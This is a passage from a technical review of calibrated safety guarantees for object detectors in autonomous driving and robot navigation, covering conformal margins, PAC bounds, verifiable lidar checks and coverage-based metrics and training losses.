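|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nine people fully covered, one covered to 90% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Nine people fully covered, one missed | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All ten covered to 95% | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

Unlike the other two losses, the area loss distinguishes a box that is slightly too small from a missing one. But as the last row shows, a system could meet an area target of 5% even if its boxes didn't fully contain a single person. Guaranteeing containment requires the box loss, or the threshold loss with a high share.

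A bound on the area loss can also guarantee containment, but only if the boxes are made much larger. If the average uncovered share is at most 5%, then at most 10% of labels, counting each image equally, can have half or more of their area uncovered. The rest have an IoGT above 0.5, so tripling the width and height of their boxes is enough to contain them. Calibrating the box loss directly requires much less enlargement.

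### Results on COCO

COCO is a large collection of everyday photographs and a standard benchmark for object detectors. Andéol and colleagues used 2,500 of its validation images for calibration and another 2,500 for testing, and tried hundreds of combinations of losses, margins and matching rules. They tested two widely used detectors, DETR and YOLOv8. Developers often use the validation images to select a model, so they acknowledge that these images may not be fully independent of the detectors.

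At a total error level of 0.1, the targets were 0.02 for the box count and 0.05 each for location and class. At 0.2, they were 0.03, 0.1 and 0.1. The researchers measured growth as the square root of the ratio of areas, which is the average growth in side length.

In the summary of the best settings, DETR's boxes grow by a factor of 1.58 at the 0.1 level with the box loss, and by 1.06 with the area loss. At the 0.2 level, the factor for the box loss is 1.32 for DETR and 3.94 for YOLOv8. These figures alone suggest that boxes must grow far more to cover whole objects than to cover most of their area, but the full results give a different impression, because all three box-loss figures come from fixed margins in pixels. The next table shows both kinds of margin when the matching rule picks the box that needs the smallest margin.

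| Detector and total level | Box loss, fixed | Box loss, proportional | Area loss, fixed | Area loss, proportional |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DETR, 0.1 | 1.58 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| DETR, 0.2 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| YOLOv8, 0.1 | 3.94 | 2.96 | 4.60 | 2.56 |
| YOLOv8, 0.2 | 3.94 | 2.56 | 2.96 | 2.56 |

For DETR, switching from fixed to proportional margins reduces the average box enlargement about as much as dropping the requirement to cover whole objects. Fixed margins look bad partly because they enlarge small boxes by a much larger factor than large ones, and small boxes dominate the average.

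Some of the YOLOv8 figures are odd. With fixed margins at the 0.1 level, boxes grow more under the area loss than under the box loss. The area loss can never exceed the box loss, so it should never need a larger margin. The factor of 3.94 is also the same at both error levels. The program finds the margin by repeatedly halving an interval, and may have stopped too early. I would not read much into differences between individual YOLOv8 results.

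The detectors also kept different numbers of boxes. At the 0.1 level, DETR kept an average of 26 boxes per image under the strict count and 19 under the relaxed count, while YOLOv8 kept 18 and 11. Andéol and colleagues see a trade-off, since a detector that keeps fewer boxes needs larger ones. These figures don't measure how much free space remains for a planner, which depends on how much of the image the enlarged boxes cover together.

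The measured losses were close to their targets. For DETR with fixed margins, the box loss was 0.049 for a target of 0.05, and 0.105 for a target of 0.1. The second loss slightly exceeded its target, which is compatible with a guarantee that holds on average.

### The best settings do not go together

The small growth factors come with longer class lists. The next table summarizes the results for DETR at the 0.2 level.

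| The method matches a label with the box that has | Growth in side length | Classes listed per box |
|---|---:|---:|
| the smallest necessary margin | 1.00 | 23.5 |
| the highest probability for the right class | 8.3 | 0.67 |
| the best mix of the two | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| the best generalised IoU | 24.5 | 34.8 |

An average below 1 means that some boxes get no class. Generalised IoU, a common variant of IoU that also takes into account how far apart two boxes are, performs worst on both measures, probably because it has little to do with the losses that the method then controls. Across all the experiments, many settings produced boxes as large as the image or lists of dozens of classes, so engineers can't expect good results from arbitrary settings.

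The matching rule probably explains the first row. If a box contains a label with 50 pixels to spare on every side, its necessary margin is −50 pixels, so the rule ranks it above a tight box that is 2 pixels short. The rule therefore tends to match a pedestrian in front of a bus with the box of the bus. That box needs no enlargement to contain her, but its class is wrong, so the list must be very long to include "person".

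This is a weakness of the guarantee because a planner may assign the bus's distance to the box containing the pedestrian's image and expect free road where she is standing. The guarantee protects her only if the planner treats everything in that direction as blocked or another sensor measures her distance.

### False alarms and inconsistent labels

The method limits missed and badly covered objects but not false alarms. In one test image, the detector mistook the moon for a kite. In another, it correctly found two zebras but added a third, larger box around both. Neither mistake raises any of the losses. Andéol and colleagues tried to control precision, the share of boxes that are correct, but it can rise or fall as the threshold changes. When they replaced it with a loss that never rises, the loss was generally too large for any setting to meet the target.

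The zebra box probably reflects COCO's labels. Annotators sometimes boxed each object in a group, sometimes the whole group, and sometimes both. For example, they labelled some books individually and others as a block. They also labelled a statue as a person. The detector did not classify the statue as a person, so the method matched that label with a clock's box.

Calibration counts a wrong label as uncovered even when the detector is right. Suppose 2% of the objects in every image have labels that no sensible box would match. A target of 5% then leaves only 3% for real errors. With a target of 1%, the margin would have to be large enough to stretch boxes like the clock's over statues, and every other box would grow by the same rule. Low error rates therefore require better labels, however good the detector is.

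### Calibrating each part of the detector

In *Towards PAC Multi-Object Detection and Tracking*, Li, Park and colleagues (2022) calibrate a separate threshold for each stage of the Faster R-CNN detector. The detector first proposes regions that may contain an object, then estimates for each region whether an object of a given class is present, and finally predicts the object's location.

The guarantee is probably approximately correct. The error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ unless the calibration images are misleading, which has a small probability $\delta$. Conformal risk control bounds only the average error rate over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn.

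To get the stronger guarantee, they permit fewer mistakes. With $n$ calibration cases, they allow the largest number $k$ for which

$$\Pr[\mathrm{Binomial}(n,\varepsilon)\le k]\ \le\ \delta.$$

The calculation for region proposals used 6,565 cases, $\varepsilon=0.03$ and a $\delta$ of about three in a million. These values permit about 137 mistakes, or 2.1%. So few mistakes would be very unlikely if the true error rate were above $\varepsilon$. The conformal rule would permit 195.

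An uncertain part of the detector can give more than one answer. For example, the presence step may output both "present" and "absent" for a region, and a cautious planner would then treat the region as occupied. The method counts a box removed by non-maximum suppression as an error, so the guarantee also covers such losses.

Li and colleagues tested the method on people and cars in COCO, with 2,476 images each for calibration and testing. The whole detector's measured error was 9.7%, below the target of 20%. That target was looser than necessary, because the paper's theorems combine the three parts' error limits of 3%, 1% and 6% into an overall limit of 13%. This total counts the proposal error twice because both later parts depend on it.

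The proposals also set a floor on the error rate that more calibration data cannot lower. Faster R-CNN outputs only a limited number of regions, so it misses some objects even if the threshold is 0. The method counts these misses as failures instead of stretching a distant box to cover the objects.

The guarantee is weaker on containment. Li and colleagues count a predicted box as matching a label if their IoU exceeds 0.25. If an engineer knows only that the IoU exceeds this threshold, the worst-case theorem requires an enlargement factor of $(2-0.25)/0.25=7$ to ensure that the predicted box contains the label. The method also keeps false detections, which Li and colleagues consider worthwhile because it finds more people.

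The researchers extended the guarantee to tracking, which links the boxes of one object across video frames. On MOT17, a collection of street videos, linking each object only to its most similar box in the next frame lost the true link in 1.2% of cases, more than the permitted 0.5%. The calibrated method kept several candidates where necessary and lost the true link in 0.4%. But they calibrated on the first half of each video and tested on the second, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on a new street.

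### Checking for obstacles without a neural network

Statistical methods allow a certain share of objects to be missed. Bansal and colleagues want engineers to be able to predict from geometry which objects a check will miss. They argue that neural networks for detection are too complex to verify fully, so they use Depth Clustering, an older algorithm that does not learn from examples. It separates the points in a lidar scan into flat, drivable ground and everything that rises above it, then groups the points above the ground into obstacles.

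They first ask what a vehicle must know to avoid a collision. It does not need the class of an obstacle, or even to tell one obstacle from another. If $O_1,\dots,O_m$ are the areas that the obstacles occupy, a position $x$ is safe if it lies outside all of them, which is the same as lying outside their union:

$$x\notin O_1\ \text{and}\ \dots\ \text{and}\ x\notin O_m\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x\notin O_1\cup\dots\cup O_m.$$

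By this argument, a vehicle can avoid collisions without the class lists in the previous methods, though they may help it plan its route. An obstacle's height matters only if the vehicle might pass underneath. Hidden obstacles don't matter as long as the vehicle detects whatever hides them, since it can't hit a car behind a wall without first hitting the wall.

Overestimating the distance to an obstacle is more dangerous than underestimating it, because the vehicle may hit the obstacle rather than brake early or take a detour. Bansal and colleagues therefore require a strict limit on how far the measured distance can exceed the true one, and planners must assume the full error every time.

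One method represents each obstacle by a line on the road, drawn through the obstacle's nearest point, that the vehicle can't cross without hitting the obstacle. The detected obstacles must cover enough of this line. This requirement is weaker than containment because the system needs no information about the obstacle's far side and can miss a limited part of the near side. The line is valid only until the next scan, when the vehicle and the obstacle have moved.

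To illustrate what a provable bound could look like, Bansal and colleagues use a simple formula. The algorithm always detects an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

$$y\ \ge\ ax+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the lidar. The necessary height increases with distance because the laser beams spread apart, and a low object far away can fall between two of them.

Such a bound implies a speed limit. If $a=0.002$ and $b=0.02$ metres (invented values), the algorithm detects every obstacle at least 10 cm tall within 40 metres. A vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 69 km/h. At a higher speed, it could hit a 10 cm obstacle that the algorithm detects too late. Engineers could also start with a desired speed and calculate what lidar they need.

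A bound like this requires someone to define what counts as a detection, state the constraints under which the formula applies, and prove that the formula holds whenever those constraints are met. The proof depends on the number and angles of the laser beams, and the algorithm relies on telling flat ground from obstacles. A hill or a damaged sensor could therefore put the vehicle outside the proven conditions, and the vehicle would need some way to detect this. Bansal and colleagues concentrate on missed obstacles, so the bound does not limit how often the algorithm reports obstacles that aren't there.

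The check would run alongside the neural network. The network finds and classifies objects for ordinary driving, and if the lidar algorithm reports an obstacle where the network has no box, the vehicle can correct the error or brake. This follows the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified component protects against faults in a more capable one. Depth Clustering is fast enough for this role because it processes a scan of 169,600 points in 40 milliseconds on one core of a small embedded computer. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* leaves the combination with the network and the control of the vehicle to later work. A companion paper, *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), covers collision avoidance under detection faults.

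## Inflated boxes for a walking robot

The calibrated guarantees so far apply to single objects or single images. A robot crossing a room takes many images, and one bad box can make it hit a chair. Dixit and colleagues therefore calibrate over whole rooms and extend the guarantee from the boxes to the robot's entire trip. Mei, Dixit and colleagues added experiments in a longer journal version, also called *Perceive With Confidence* (2025).

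### Larger boxes change what the robot sees

Suppose engineers let a robot walk through furnished rooms, compare its boxes with the labels in the images it records, and calculate a margin as for the railway signals. Once they add the margin to the boxes, the larger boxes cover some gaps between chairs, so the planner chooses other paths. The robot now sees chairs from behind, or from distances that were rare in the recorded images. If the detector draws worse boxes from these viewpoints, the margin is too small. The engineers could record new images and calibrate again, but the new margin would change the paths again.

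The conformal proof fails here because the new images no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration images. The railway studies did not have this problem, since a train follows its track regardless of the boxes.

A change to the planner has the same effect. In one simulation, safety figures measured with one planner were a poor guide to the results with another. Mei and colleagues made the second planner give ten times as much weight to the remaining distance to the goal. With a margin calibrated on the average over positions, the share of rooms with a misdetection rose from 54% to 64%. The share with a collision fell from 14% to 2%, although Mei and colleagues say a larger shift leads to more collisions.

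### One score for a whole room

The remedy is to treat a room, with all its furniture, as a single data point. Let $S$ be a fixed set of positions in the room, $O$ the space that the obstacles occupy, and $\hat O_s(q)$ the space that the predicted boxes cover from position $s$ after a margin of $q$ metres on every side. The room's score is

$$U=\min\{q:\ O\subseteq \hat O_s(q)\ \text{for all } s\in S\}.$$

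For example, suppose a room has two chairs and the engineers check three positions. From the door, the boxes need margins of 5 and 10 cm. From the window, they need 2 and 60 cm. From the corner, only the first chair is visible, and its box needs 15 cm. The room's score is 60 cm, even if the robot rarely stands at the window.

The engineers compute such a score for each of 400 rooms and choose the margin by rank, as with the railway signals. In a new room, the margin is large enough for *all* the sampled positions at once with the chosen probability, so it doesn't matter which positions the planner visits or in what order.

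The score also accounts for chairs that have no box of their own. The method keeps the 15 most likely boxes in each image and requires only that together they cover the obstacles. If the detector misses a chair, the margin has to grow until a neighbouring box covers it, which gives that room a very high score. From each position, the engineers compare the boxes only with the parts of the furniture that the robot could see, and leave the hidden parts to the planner.

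### Ninety-nine per cent confidence in one calibration set

With 400 rooms and an accepted failure rate of 15%, the usual rank is $401\times0.85$, rounded up to 341, so the margin would be the 341st smallest score. But the 85% success rate is again an average over possible calibration sets, and the true rate would be lower for nearly half of them.

Dixit and colleagues therefore ask, like Li and colleagues, for a guarantee that holds for nearly all calibration sets, in this case at least 99% of them. A score's success rate is the share of all possible rooms that score no higher. If no two scores are equal, the success rates of the 400 calibration scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the $k$-th smallest of them follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $401-k$. The engineers need the smallest $k$ for which the 1% quantile of this distribution is at least 0.85.

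The answer is $k=357$, as one can check with Li and colleagues' binomial formula. The success rate is below 85% only if at most 43 of the 400 calibration rooms come from the worst 15% of all rooms. The expected number is about 60, and the probability of getting 43 or fewer is just under 1%. The probability of getting 44 or fewer is about 1.3%, which is too high. The corrected margin therefore leaves at most 43 calibration rooms uncovered, where the usual rule allows 59.

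A smaller calibration set needs a larger margin for the same confidence. With 100 rooms, only 6 may need more than the chosen margin, so the margin is the 94th smallest score instead of the 86th. With fewer than 29 rooms, even the largest score is too small a margin for that confidence.

The paper's first proposition states that, with 99% probability over the draw of the calibration rooms, at most a user-chosen share $\varepsilon$ of new rooms contain a misdetection. A room contains a misdetection if, from at least one sampled position, some visible part of an obstacle lies outside the enlarged boxes.

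### From containment to collisions

The second proposition bounds collisions by the same number for any safe planner, meaning one that accounts for the robot's dynamics and moves it only through space known to be free. The planner in the experiments never lets the robot enter a state from which it could no longer avoid a collision, such as moving too fast to stop before the edge of the known free space. If the goal is out of sight, the robot first walks to a point on that edge.

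The proof is short. In a room where the margin works from every position, the space outside the boxes never includes a visible part of an obstacle. Whatever the robot can't see counts as unknown, and the planner stays out of it. The robot therefore can't hit anything in such a room. A collision requires a room in which the margin fails, and at most a share $\varepsilon$ of rooms are like that. (One formula in the journal version counts a failure only if the predicted free space includes *all* the occupied space. Any overlap has to count, and with that correction the argument works.)

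The bound limits the share of rooms where the margin fails, not the share of trips. If a robot crosses the same living room every day and the margin fails in that room, the danger recurs every day.

### Why the boxes can shrink again

In the main simulation, the margin was 75 cm. A chair 50 cm wide and deep then takes up 2 × 2 m, and five such chairs can block 20 of the 64 square metres in an 8 × 8 m room. The robot would often find no way through if it had to keep these boxes.

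It doesn't have to. After each new image, a filter keeps as occupied only the space that was occupied before *and* is occupied in the new prediction:

$$O_{t+1}=O_t\cap\hat O_{t+1}.$$

Suppose a chair stands between 3.0 and 3.5 m along a wall. The enlarged box runs from 2.1 to 4.3 m in the first view and from 2.7 to 4.6 m in the second. Their intersection, from 2.7 to 4.3 m, is narrower than either box and still contains the chair, because both boxes do. Floor that the robot has not yet seen stays unknown, so the robot doesn't mark the chair's space as free when it looks away.

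The filter is safe only because the guarantee covers every position at once. If the prediction from one view cuts off part of a chair, the intersection loses that part permanently. If an 85% guarantee applied to each image separately, intersecting the predictions from 20 images would give 20 chances to make this mistake. Because the guarantee applies to the whole room, either every prediction contains the visible obstacles or the room is already among the permitted failures, so taking more views adds no risk.

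### Results in simulated rooms

Dixit and colleagues used 3DETR, a ready-made network that draws 3D boxes in point clouds. The simulated rooms measured 8 × 8 m and contained one to five chairs, based on designs of real furniture. The robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1, had to get within a metre of a goal about 7 m away in less than 140 seconds. They accepted a failure rate of 15% and ran each test in 100 new rooms.

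The most informative baseline also uses conformal prediction, but bounds the failure rate averaged over both rooms and positions. A third method enlarges each box more when the detector's confidence in it is lower.

| How the margin was chosen | Margin | Rooms with a collision | Rooms with a misdetection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Worst position in each room | 0.75 m | 0% | 0% or 7% |
| The same, after retraining on 200 rooms | 0.64 m | 0% | 1% |
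| Average over positions | 0.05 m | 14% | 54% |
| Detector's confidence | varies | 3% | 67% |

The first row has two figures because Mei and colleagues report 0% in one comparison and 7% in two others, all with the same margin. Both are below the permitted 15%. They also report a 70% reduction in misdetections compared with the uncalibrated detector, presumably in percentage points.

The 75 cm and 5 cm margins differ because they average over different things. The boxes are nearly right from most positions, so a small margin is enough for 85% of positions. But if a box is too small from 15% of positions, a robot that takes 20 independent views has a 96% chance of getting at least one bad box. Views along a real path resemble each other, so the actual chance is lower, but still far above 15%.

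The averaged method still met the collision target in these rooms, with a collision rate of 14% against a permitted 15%. Many of its misdetections were in places the robot had no reason to enter. The researchers also tested a single chair placed directly between the robot and its goal, where a misdetection would matter. In that test, the averaged method and the uncalibrated detector both exceeded the permitted collision rate, while the whole-room method stayed within it.

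The larger margin keeps the robot from completing some trips. The robot reached its goal in 90% of rooms with the whole-room margin and in 97% with the confidence-based one.

### A better detector needs a smaller margin

Retraining the detector on rooms like those in which it will work can reduce this cost. Dixit and colleagues first replaced the usual training objective, a variant of IoU, with one that favours containment. For a label $A$, a prediction $B$, and the smallest convex shape $C$ around both, their objective is

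$$w_1\frac{|A\setminus B|}{|A|}+w_2\frac{|B\setminus A|}{|B|}+w_3\frac{|C\setminus(A\cup B)|}{|C|}.$$

The first term, $1-\mathrm{IoGT}$, matters most. The second keeps the box from growing too large, and the third gives the training procedure a direction to move a box that doesn't touch the label.

Rooms used for retraining can't also serve for calibration. Mei and colleagues split 400 rooms in three ways:

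| Retraining + calibration | Margin | Goal reached |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 + 300 rooms | 0.68 m | 89% |
| 200 + 200 rooms | 0.64 m | 94% |
| 300 + 100 rooms | 0.93 m | 76% |

The last split probably gave the best detector, but its margin is the largest. With only 100 calibration rooms, 99% confidence requires raising the margin to the 94th smallest score, which cancels any gain from the retraining.

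The journal version also tests a method without boxes. The boxes in the main experiment are parallel to the walls, so they fit badly around chairs that stand at an angle. When the simulated rooms contained such chairs, the margin rose to 1.10 m, and the robot sometimes got stuck. Mei and colleagues then used a network called NU-MCC, which estimates how far each point in space is from the nearest surface. Every point closer than a threshold counts as occupied, and they calibrated the threshold the same way as the margin. The collision and misdetection rates stayed within 15%, and the robot reached its goal more often (by 46% according to the abstract, 40% according to the results). The proofs also cover this method because they only need a predicted region that grows steadily as one parameter increases.

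### Results on the real robot

For the hardware test, the researchers set up 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs in an 8 × 8 m room. None of these chairs had appeared in the detector's training or calibration data. Some arrangements hid the goal, and some left gaps about 1.8 m wide, which shrank to about 0.4 m once the boxes were inflated. The robot walked at 0.4 m/s on average and had 60 seconds to reach its goal.

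The whole-room margin was 73 cm, and the averaged margin was 2 cm. The robot avoided collisions in 27 of the 30 arrangements with the whole-room margin. With the averaged margin, it hit a chair in 15 arrangements, and every trial included a misdetection. The paths were about equally long.

Mei and colleagues report a 93.3% reduction in misdetections, which leaves 2 arrangements with a misdetection, but 3 arrangements ended in a collision. If both figures are right, in at least one arrangement the robot hit a chair even though its free space never overlapped one. The boxes can't have caused that collision, so the error must have been elsewhere, such as in the robot's estimate of its position or its control of its legs.

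A second series used 15 new arrangements and an average speed of 1.5 m/s. With the whole-room method, the robot collided in 3 of them, or 20%, which exceeds the target of 15%. This is weak evidence against the guarantee, because a true rate of exactly 15% would produce three or more collisions in 15 trials about 40% of the time. With the averaged method, the robot collided in 10. It reached the goal in 8 arrangements with the whole-room method and in 5 with the averaged one.

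The guarantee did not strictly apply to either series, because the margins came from simulated rooms with one to five chairs and the real room contained more. The researchers sensibly chose a depth-based detector, since depth measurements differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do. The 27 safe trials are evidence that the margin transfers to a real room, but they do not test the theorem.

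### Where the assumptions can fail

The new rooms must come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, and the rooms here contained only chairs. A glass table or a hanging lamp may cause errors that chairs don't. The engineers can add such objects to the calibration set, but only if they anticipate them.

Checking every point in a room is impossible, so the score covers a finite sample of positions. The main text gives 400 positions for the box experiment, while the appendix gives 2,000. If 400 positions were spread evenly over 64 square metres, they would be about 40 cm apart. A real robot also takes images between these points, where the guarantee doesn't formally hold. The planner chooses its path from the same sample, so using fewer positions made it harder to find one. With 1,050 positions, it found a way to the goal in only 47% of rooms.

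**The robot has to know where it stood for each view**, because the filter combines boxes from different moments. In the example above, suppose the robot's position estimate has drifted by half a metre by the second view. The second box then appears to run from 3.2 to 5.1 m, so the intersection starts at 3.2 m and 20 cm of the chair counts as free floor. The real robot estimated its position from its camera and motion sensors.

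Mei and colleagues treat sensor errors as part of the room, so a given position in a given room always produces the same error. This covers errors that grow with distance or are similar at neighbouring positions, but not noise that changes from one moment to the next. To cover that noise, they suggest adding time to the robot's state, which would multiply the number of cases to check.

### Ellipsoids for a safety controller

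*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (Dong, Wu and Fang, 2026) applies the same idea to ellipsoids. The method fits an ellipsoid around the points that a noisy depth sensor measures on each obstacle. For every calibration case, it finds the smallest scaling that makes the ellipsoid contain the obstacle's true points. With 5,000 cases and an accepted failure rate of 5%, the scaling factor was 1.346. The factor applies to squared distances, so each axis grows by a factor of its square root, or about 16%.

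A controller uses the ellipsoids to correct the robot's commands as it moves. It relies on a control barrier function, a measure of the distance to each obstacle that the controller must keep at or above zero. The closer the robot gets to an obstacle, the more slowly it may approach. When several obstacles limit the robot's motion at once, there might be no permitted command that satisfies every limit, so a second condition steers the robot away from situations where few commands remain.

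In simulation, the robot succeeded in 96.1% of trials. It succeeded in 90.7% without the enlargement and in 94.6% without the second condition. Dong and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real robot.

Their guarantee is weaker than the one for whole rooms, because each calibration case is one obstacle in one measurement. If a robot passes five obstacles and each ellipsoid has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 25%. Every new measurement produces new ellipsoids, each of which can fail. To bound collisions over an entire trip, one would have to score whole environments here too, and the factor would almost certainly be larger than 1.346.

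### Moving obstacles

Both methods assume that obstacles stand still. The filter needs this assumption because it never changes the label of floor it has marked as free. If a person walks into an area that the robot has already seen, the map still shows that area as free, even when the newest box contains the person.

Engineers could let old information expire, but the robot would quickly lose much of the space it can treat as free. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 75 cm in the half second between two updates, as much as the whole margin in the simulation. Someone may also step out from behind a cupboard, so the edge of every unseen area would have to advance at walking speed. After two seconds without a new view, it would have moved 3 m into the free space of an 8-metre room.

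Mei and colleagues cite earlier conformal methods for planning among moving agents. They say related earlier work either covers a single environment, assumes a known one, or ignores how the robot's path changes what it sees. As future work, they propose to calibrate both the positions and the predicted types of moving agents, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and combine this with a planner that anticipates how the agents will react. Dong and colleagues also leave moving obstacles to future work.

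## Covering 3D objects as seen from the vehicle

Guaranteeing full containment can require very large 3D boxes. At an IoU of 0.5, the worst-case factor makes a box 27 times as large, and the walking robot's 75 cm margin would make a car's box almost as wide as its lane. *Safety Metrics and Losses for Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), another version of the paper on IoGT, argues that a car needs only a predicted box that covers the label from the vehicle's viewpoint and is no farther away than the label. A planner that receives such a box should react at least as safely as if it knew the true distance. The box is allowed to be too short at the back, because a driver cares about the sides of an obstacle that face the car.

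### The condition in two views

Liao and colleagues compare the boxes in the camera image and in the view from above. For the image, they project the eight corners of each 3D box and draw the smallest upright rectangle around them. Write $P_{\text{img}}$ and $G_{\text{img}}$ for these rectangles. From above, each box is a rectangle at some angle to the road. Let $v_P$ and $v_G$ be the corners nearest to the vehicle, which sits at the origin, and let $F_P$ and $F_G$ be the pairs of sides that meet at those corners. A prediction is safe if

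$$G_{\text{img}}\subseteq P_{\text{img}},\qquad \|v_P\|\le\|v_G\|,\qquad F_P\cap F_G=\varnothing.$$

The prediction must contain the label in the image, its nearest corner must be no farther away than the label's, and the front sides of the two boxes must not cross.

Containment in the image is not enough by itself, because a larger box farther away can cover the same pixels. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall is 20 m ahead of a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The car's rear takes up 90 × 75 pixels. A predicted box 4 m wide and 3.2 m tall at 40 m takes up 100 × 80 pixels, so it can cover the car completely. The distance condition rejects this box, which would make the planner overestimate the free road ahead by 20 m.

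This error also requires a mistake in height. If the camera is 1.5 m above a flat road, the distant box can cover the car's wheels in the image only if it extends 1.5 m below the road surface. For boxes that stand on a flat road, a lower bottom edge in the image always means a shorter distance. Engineers could therefore rule out much of the problem by forcing every box onto the ground, but this would not work on hills.

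The third condition is for boxes with the wrong heading. Suppose the prediction's nearest corner is 10 cm in front of the label's, but its 2-metre rear side points 10 degrees too far away from the vehicle. The other end of that side is then about 25 cm behind the label's, and part of the object sticks out of the predicted box towards the vehicle. The two sides cross, so the prediction fails.

### Is the condition necessary and sufficient?

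Liao and colleagues call these conditions necessary and sufficient for their requirement. Taken literally, they are neither.

The three conditions are not sufficient because the nearest corner of the prediction can lie in a different direction from the label. Suppose a pedestrian stands straight ahead, and the near side of her label is 9.7 m away. The predicted box is 12 m long, like a bus standing diagonally across the road. Its nearest corner is 7 m ahead and 4 m to the left, so 8.1 m from the vehicle. From there, its long side runs behind the pedestrian and crosses the line straight ahead at 12 m. The box meets all three conditions because it contains her in the image, has the nearer corner and doesn't cross her front sides, yet she stands 2.3 m in front of it. A sensible matching rule would hardly ever pair this box with her, so the case is unlikely to affect an experiment, but a proof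 would have to exclude it.

The conditions are not necessary either. Suppose a car's label is 2 m wide and its rear is 10 m straight ahead, so its nearest corners are 10.05 m away. A prediction 3.6 m wide with its rear at 9.9 m covers the car and is nearer in every direction. But its nearest corners are farther to the side, which puts them 10.06 m from the vehicle, so it fails the distance condition. In a later description of the method, Liao and colleagues refer to the closest *points* of the boxes, and comparing those instead of corners would remove this error.

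An exact condition compares the two boxes direction by direction. Let $r_P(\theta)$ and $r_G(\theta)$ be the distances at which a ray from the vehicle in direction $\theta$ first meets the prediction and the label, seen from above. The prediction covers the label and is no farther away if

$$r_P(\theta)\le r_G(\theta)\quad\text{for every direction }\theta\text{ in which the ray meets the label.}$$

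Because the boxes have straight sides, checking the directions of the visible corners of both boxes is enough. The condition means that every part of the label lies either inside the predicted box or in the area that the box hides from the vehicle.

Replacing the outlines in the image with rectangles does less harm. A cuboid seen at an angle has a six-sided outline. The rectangle around a prediction can therefore contain the label's rectangle even when a top corner of the label lies outside the prediction's outline. But the rectangle has the same left and right limits as the outline, and those determine whether the car can drive past. The uncovered corner matters mainly if the vehicle might pass underneath something.

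Treating the vehicle as a point has larger consequences, because a small box close by can hide a large object behind it. Suppose the rear of a truck is 2.5 m wide and 10 m away, and the predicted box is 1.25 m wide and 5 m away. From the origin, the box covers the truck exactly. But if a car 1.8 m wide steers just past the box and continues straight, it hits the truck with about 60 cm of its width.

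The requirement therefore suits a planner that also keeps the car's whole body out of the shadows, as the walking robot's planner does when it treats hidden floor as unknown. The car's width then makes no difference, because the truck is in the shadow. The Autoware module described in the first section checks only for overlap with the boxes, so it still needs boxes that fully contain the objects.

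### Parked boxes, overtaking and speed

As the first section mentioned, a detector that places every box right in front of the car would fail only the usual accuracy measures. Liao and colleagues treat all safe predictions as equally safe, though not equally accurate. They don't require the detector to predict the right class, since the car should avoid hitting anything, but they allow classes to be weighted if a planner needs it.

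Overtaking is a harder case for their argument that the back sides don't matter. Suppose a truck is 16 m long and the detector, which sees only its rear, predicts 8 m. This prediction can be safe by their definition. If the truck drives at 80 km/h and the car at 100 km/h, passing the missing 8 m takes 1.4 seconds and 40 m of road, which could be too much with oncoming traffic. The requirement applies again in every new frame, and the truck's side becomes a front side that the box must cover as the car draws level, but by then the car is already in the other lane.

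Single frames also don't show speed. Suppose a car 20 m ahead moves at the same speed as the automated vehicle. The detector places it at 18 m, and a tenth of a second later at 18.5 m. Both boxes are safe, but a tracker that compares them will calculate that the car ahead is pulling away at 5 m/s. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong motion model can cause a collision even after two frames with underestimated distances. They add that a tracker can also help by retaining an object that the detector misses in one frame. They leave both effects outside their scope and propose separate safety requirements for tracking and prediction.

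### A score for partly safe boxes

The three conditions give only a yes or a no. To measure how far a prediction falls short, Liao and colleagues multiply three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{IoGT}(P_{\text{img}},G_{\text{img}})\times\min\!\left(1,\frac{\|v_G\|}{\|v_P\|}\right)\times\mathrm{IoGT}(P_{\text{above}},G_{\text{above}}).$$

The middle factor falls below 1 only if the prediction is too far away. A second version of the score averages the image part and the part from above instead of multiplying them.

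As a side effect, the last factor rewards full containment from above, which is deliberately not required. Liao and colleagues chose it to save computation. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) drops this factor. Its score, called USC for "uncompromising spatial constraints", multiplies the image IoGT by the geometric mean of three distance ratios, one for the closest point and one each for the outermost visible corners on the left and right. (The printed formula takes the maximum of 1 and each ratio, but the accompanying description requires the minimum.)

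The table compares the scores for a car 4.5 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall whose rear is 20 m ahead. Both predictions have the right size and heading, but one is 2 m too far away and the other 2 m too close. The camera is again 1.5 m above the road.

| | 2 m too far | 2 m too close |
|---|---:|---:|
| IoGT in the image | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Distance ratio, at most 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| IoGT from above | 0.56 | 0.56 |
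| Product of all three (2022) | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Average version (2022) | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| USC (2026) | 0.75 | 1.00 |

IoU measured from above is the same for both predictions. The prediction that is too close to the vehicle meets the requirement, so it should get a full score, but only USC gives it one.

These scores apply only to matched pairs, so they don't account for missed objects. The 2026 version therefore averages USC with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), a standard measure that includes missed and false detections. Liao and colleagues had earlier compared these measures with how often a simulated vehicle crashed. The correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.70 for mean average precision, 0.81 for both NDS and USC alone, and 0.93 for the two combined.

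### Training a detector to cover objects

A measure of coverage can also serve as a training objective. Liao and colleagues add the uncovered share of the label's volume to the usual loss:

$$L=\lambda\,(1-\mathrm{IoGT})+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{accuracy}}.$$

The first term becomes 0 once the prediction contains the label and stays there however large the box grows, so the accuracy term has to limit the box's size. Their experiments use $\lambda=0.2$, and they suggest starting with a lower value and raising it during training.

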